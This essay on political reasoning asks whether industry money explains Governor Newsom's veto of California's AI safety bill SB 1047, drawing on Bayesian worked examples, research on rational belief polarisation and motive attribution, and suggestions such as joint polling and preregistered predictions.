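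An observer's conclusion can depend heavily on what they count as money. The Guardian's article counts lobbyists and campaign contributions, including more than $4 million that three of the letter's signatories had received from the industry over their careers. It also mentions Li's investors, the job Representative Lofgren's daughter had as a lawyer for Google, and the $16 million to $80 million in technology shares and options that Pelosi's husband owned. Pelosi's spokesperson said she owned no stocks herself and had no part in the transactions.

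Two observers can agree about every pressure on Newsom and still disagree about whether money caused the veto, because they count different things as money. In the earlier invented example, the industry's campaign, the House Democrats' letter and Newsom's own doubts each had a 50% chance of being enough for a veto. If only the campaign counts as money, the probability that the money was necessary is 14%. If the letter counts too, removing the money removes both, and the chance of a veto falls from 87.5% to 50%. The probability that the money was necessary is then (87.5 − 50) / 87.5, or 43%, which is three times as high.

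The higher figure would be justified only if the signatories wouldn't have written the letter without the donations. The three who received the $4 million represented Silicon Valley, so they would probably have received money from its companies and their employees whatever they thought of the bill.

Disagreements about prior odds and trust are harder to resolve. The Guardian article presents Newsom's veto of a popular bill as puzzling, which makes sense if governors usually follow the polls. A reader who thinks governors often ignore the polls on subjects few voters follow would not find the veto puzzling.

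### How the same letter can move two people apart

Two hypothetical observers, Ana and Ben, initially think pressure and conviction are equally likely explanations for a governor's veto. They then read his stated reason, that the bill should have covered small models too. Ana thinks he is three times as likely to write this if he yielded to pressure as if he meant it, while Ben thinks the reverse. Ana's probability that pressure explains the veto therefore rises from 50% to 75%, while Ben's falls to 25%.

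One observer may be a poor judge of politicians, but the two could also agree about how governors behave and disagree about one background fact. Suppose both accept these invented figures for how often a governor would give this reason.

| | If experts and officials seriously hold this view | If hardly anyone holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Governor acting on conviction | 45% | 5% |
| Governor yielding to pressure | 15% | 15% |

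Ben believes that people seriously hold the view, so he takes the explanation as evidence for conviction over pressure, by 45 to 15. Ana believes that hardly anyone does, so she takes it as evidence for pressure, by 15 to 5. If each were only 90% sure of their background belief, Ana would put the probability of pressure at about 63% and Ben at about 27%.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when the same evidence can rationally move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If they agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and nothing else affects it, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if a third factor also affects the evidence and they disagree about that factor. In the paper's example, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see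 that white is winning, but one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

When Jern and colleagues simulated such situations with randomly chosen probabilities, the two people's beliefs moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of trials. The researchers claim only that polarisation alone doesn't prove irrationality, not that real people usually polarise for good reasons.

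Ana and Ben can investigate their background fact. Piper asked whether a single person in California believed that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow, but some people wanted the kind of regulation Newsom described. The writer Timothy Lee argued for regulating how people use AI instead of how companies build it, and Newsom's own expert panel later warned that small companies could build risky models. Even Mowshowitz thought Newsom's preference for regulating uses was wrong but not absurd. This should move Ana somewhat closer to Ben's view.

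Ana can reply that Newsom had voiced concern about small developers less than two weeks before he objected that the bill spared them. Michael Cohen, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill didn't go far enough. Documents could show whether he did, which would be useful to both of them.

### Why whole camps move apart

Misunderstandings between pairs of people don't explain why a bill's supporters and opponents, as groups, interpret a veto in opposite ways. If people's background beliefs were unrelated to their views on political money, some pairs would disagree more and others less, but neither group's overall view would shift.

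*Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) explains how whole groups can polarise without reasoning badly. In one experiment it discusses, people read about a false alarm that briefly put the United States on a higher state of readiness for nuclear war. People who already thought nuclear deterrence was safe became more confident, and those who thought it unsafe became more worried. Most of them had heard of the incident before. Someone who cares most about safeguards would have found such incidents reassuring in the past, and someone more concerned with avoiding malfunctions would have found them alarming. Their initial opinions came from interpreting similar evidence the same way they interpreted this incident.

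Two observers could also reach opposite conclusions from the same vetoes. Suppose Ana and Ben start at even odds on whether pressure generally explains a governor's technology vetoes, and then read his explanations of three of them. If each explanation shifts Ana's odds by a factor of three toward pressure and Ben's by the same factor away from it, Ana reaches 27 to 1 in favour of pressure, or 96%, and Ben reaches 4%. A fourth veto moves them to 99% and 1%. They should be less confident than this, because one governor's explanations aren't independent of each other, but each could have reached a firm view without ignoring any evidence.

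In Benoît and Dubra's model, experts who know the same evidence and still disagree are especially prone to polarise, so the people who follow AI politics most closely may move furthest apart. The model also predicts that an unfamiliar kind of evidence won't polarise a group, because people didn't form their initial opinions from anything like it. Another public explanation of a veto may push the two camps further apart, while a log of the governor's calls probably wouldn't.

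Rational polarisation has a limit. Dorst notes in *Rational Polarization* that under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current opinion has to match her best estimate of her future rational opinion. Ana therefore can't expect in advance that reading the governor's letter will make her more suspicious. With the figures above, she should expect a 10% chance of finding this explanation, which would raise her suspicion to 75%, and a 90% chance of finding a different one, which would lower it to about 47%. The weighted average is 50%, where she started. Dorst argues that people can sometimes rationally predict which way their opinions will move, but only if one of these assumptions is dropped. Under the standard assumptions, a commentator who knows before a governor speaks that his reasons will confirm her suspicions is no longer treating those reasons as evidence.

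### Asking the participants who had influence

The attributed-influence method is one way around these problems. It asks the groups involved to rate their own influence or each other's, and outside experts can rate everyone's. Dür notes that this is fairly simple and covers every channel of influence, including ones that leave no documents. But most participants have a motive to misreport who had influence.

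| Who is speaking | Reason to overstate the industry's influence | Reason to understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry lobbyists and super PACs | To impress clients and donors, or frighten politicians | To avoid a backlash or a new opposing group |
| Officials who sided with the industry | Very little | To look independent |
| Groups that lost to the industry | To excuse the defeat and rally supporters | To avoid scaring off the next bill's sponsor |
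| Groups that beat the industry | To make the win look harder | To show donors and politicians that the industry is beatable |

Leading the Future's subdued statement about Bores fits the first row. The group had wanted politicians to notice its attack on Bores, but boasting after he lost could have helped its opponents raise money. A group that doubted its money had made the difference might also write a subdued statement, so this one isn't good evidence either way.

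Groups that favour regulation have similar incentives. The day Leading the Future named Bores as a target, The Tech Oversight Project (2025) announced that the attacks would strengthen his reputation as a champion of AI safety. Our Revolution, a progressive group, built its endorsement of Bores around the billionaires who were spending against him. Both groups had a reason to make the threat sound large, whether or not it was. Carson's group put more than $63 million into the midterms and needs its donors to believe the money was well spent. Those donors include people who made their money in AI, so "a crushing blow to the AI industry" is also a claim that political money from one part of the industry beat money from another.

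Dür found the same pattern in European trade policy, where campaigning organisations and business lobbyists complain about each other's power. Outside experts have less to gain from a particular answer, but they may generalise from a few famous cases or repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful. People also misremember events, since they tend to impose a story on unconnected ones.

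A researcher can reduce the bias by comparing the same rater's scores for industry influence on several bills. Suppose a trade association rates its own influence at 6 out of 10 on one bill and 3 on another, while a group that favours regulation gives the association 9 and 5. They disagree about how much influence the association had, but agree that it had more on the first bill. If each side overstates or understates the influence by the same amount every time, comparing its scores cancels out the error. This works badly for SB 1047 and SB 315, because groups that favour regulation lost the first and won the second, and losing gives them a reason to rate the industry's influence higher. Two bills with the same outcome would make a better comparison.

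### How people explain their opponents' motives

People also judge motives differently depending on whose motives they are. In the first study in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) randomly assigned 285 American Democrats and Republicans to explain why either their own party or the other party engages in conflict. Participants rated how much that party was motivated by love of its own side and by hate of the other side.

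| Study and group rated | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Study 1, other party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Study 5, other party, no payment for accuracy | 3.89 | 5.27 |
| Study 5, other party, payment for accuracy | 4.70 | 4.35 |

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014, *Supporting Information*) found a pattern that did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Israelis and Palestinians showed it too, although Palestinians rated their own side's love and hate almost equally (3.34 and 3.29). In a sample of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hate were somewhat less willing to negotiate (correlation of −0.23).

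In the fifth study, Waytz and colleagues asked 331 Democrats and Republicans to rate both parties, and offered about half of them, chosen at random, money for judging the other party accurately. Among those offered money, the pattern for the other party reversed, as the last two rows show. This suggests that people can describe their opponents more generously when they have a reason to, though some may only have guessed which answer would earn the money.

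Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found the same asymmetry in two online samples of 635 and 641 American partisans. Those who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly but didn't judge their own party's motives any differently. The studies weren't preregistered. They also measured how threatened people felt but didn't vary it experimentally, so they can't show that threat causes the harsher judgements.

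These results apply only partly to arguments about AI money. They make it likely that each camp will attribute its own spending to concern for the public and its opponents' spending to a worse motive. Mowshowitz used wording close to the experiment's when he called it the charitable interpretation that some people who celebrated the veto weren't acting largely from rage, hatred and spite. But participants in the experiments rated love and hate, and none judged greed or whether a third person, such as a governor, had yielded to money. Most were members of the public, while many people who write about AI bills do so professionally. Waytz and colleagues also use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not an error, so their results don't show that either camp is wrong about the other.

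A more direct experiment would describe the same campaign against a bill to all participants, but tell a random half that AI companies had paid for it and the other half that a safety group had. It would then ask whether the money decided the outcome. If supporters of regulation saw decisive influence mainly when told that AI companies had paid, and opponents mainly when told that the safety group had, the gap would measure how much their answers depend on who paid.

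### Practices that narrow the gap

People on opposite sides of a bill can collect evidence together. The AI Policy Institute, a group sympathetic to SB 1047, had published polls showing strong support for the bill, but critics suspected that its questions were biased. In September 2024 it wrote a new poll with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, and randomised the order of the arguments for and against. Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%, compared with 59% to 20% in the institute's earlier poll. The lead fell only from 39 points to 37, so the original wording had made little difference.

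The joint poll settled that question but left open how much Newsom should have cared. Mowshowitz accepted that most voters hadn't thought much about the bill, and Ball argued that a bill's popularity doesn't show whether it is good. If both sides had also agreed beforehand on how often governors veto popular bills that few voters follow, the poll would have helped them judge the role of money.

Recording predictions before a decision prevents people from claiming afterwards that they knew what would happen. After the veto, Ball said it had been obvious to anyone paying attention since Newsom's remarks about a chilling effect. On Polymarket, a prediction market, the chance that Newsom would sign had fallen from 46% to 20% on the day of those remarks, so traders thought a veto likely but far from certain. Ball thought the traders had judged badly. If he had published his own probability on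 17 September, readers could see how confident he was then.

Predictions made over several bills can also test people's theories. Suppose one analyst gives an 80% chance of a veto whenever companies spend heavily against a bill, and another gives 30%. Each veto favours the first analyst by 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1, and each signature favours the second by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1. Five vetoes in a row would favour the first by about 135 to 1. But companies may choose to fight bills that governors already dislike, so vetoes alone wouldn't show that the spending caused them. The analysts should also predict something on which their explanations disagree, such as what changes the governor's staff will ask the sponsor to make.

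They can do the same for a decision that has already happened, if relevant documents remain unseen. Researchers who write down how they will interpret evidence before collecting it call this preregistration. Ana and Ben, who ended up 75% and 25% confident that Newsom yielded to pressure, might agree to look for a message in which his staff asked Wiener to cover smaller models. They might also agree that the search would find one 20% of the time if Newsom acted on conviction and 2% of the time if he yielded to pressure. Finding it would lower Ana's confidence to 23% and Ben's to 3%, narrowing the gap from 50 points to 20. Finding nothing would raise their confidence only to 79% and 29%. They should agree on the 20% and 2% before requesting the records, because afterwards Ana may dismiss a message as being for show, and Ben may explain its absence by saying that nobody would have put such a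 request in writing.
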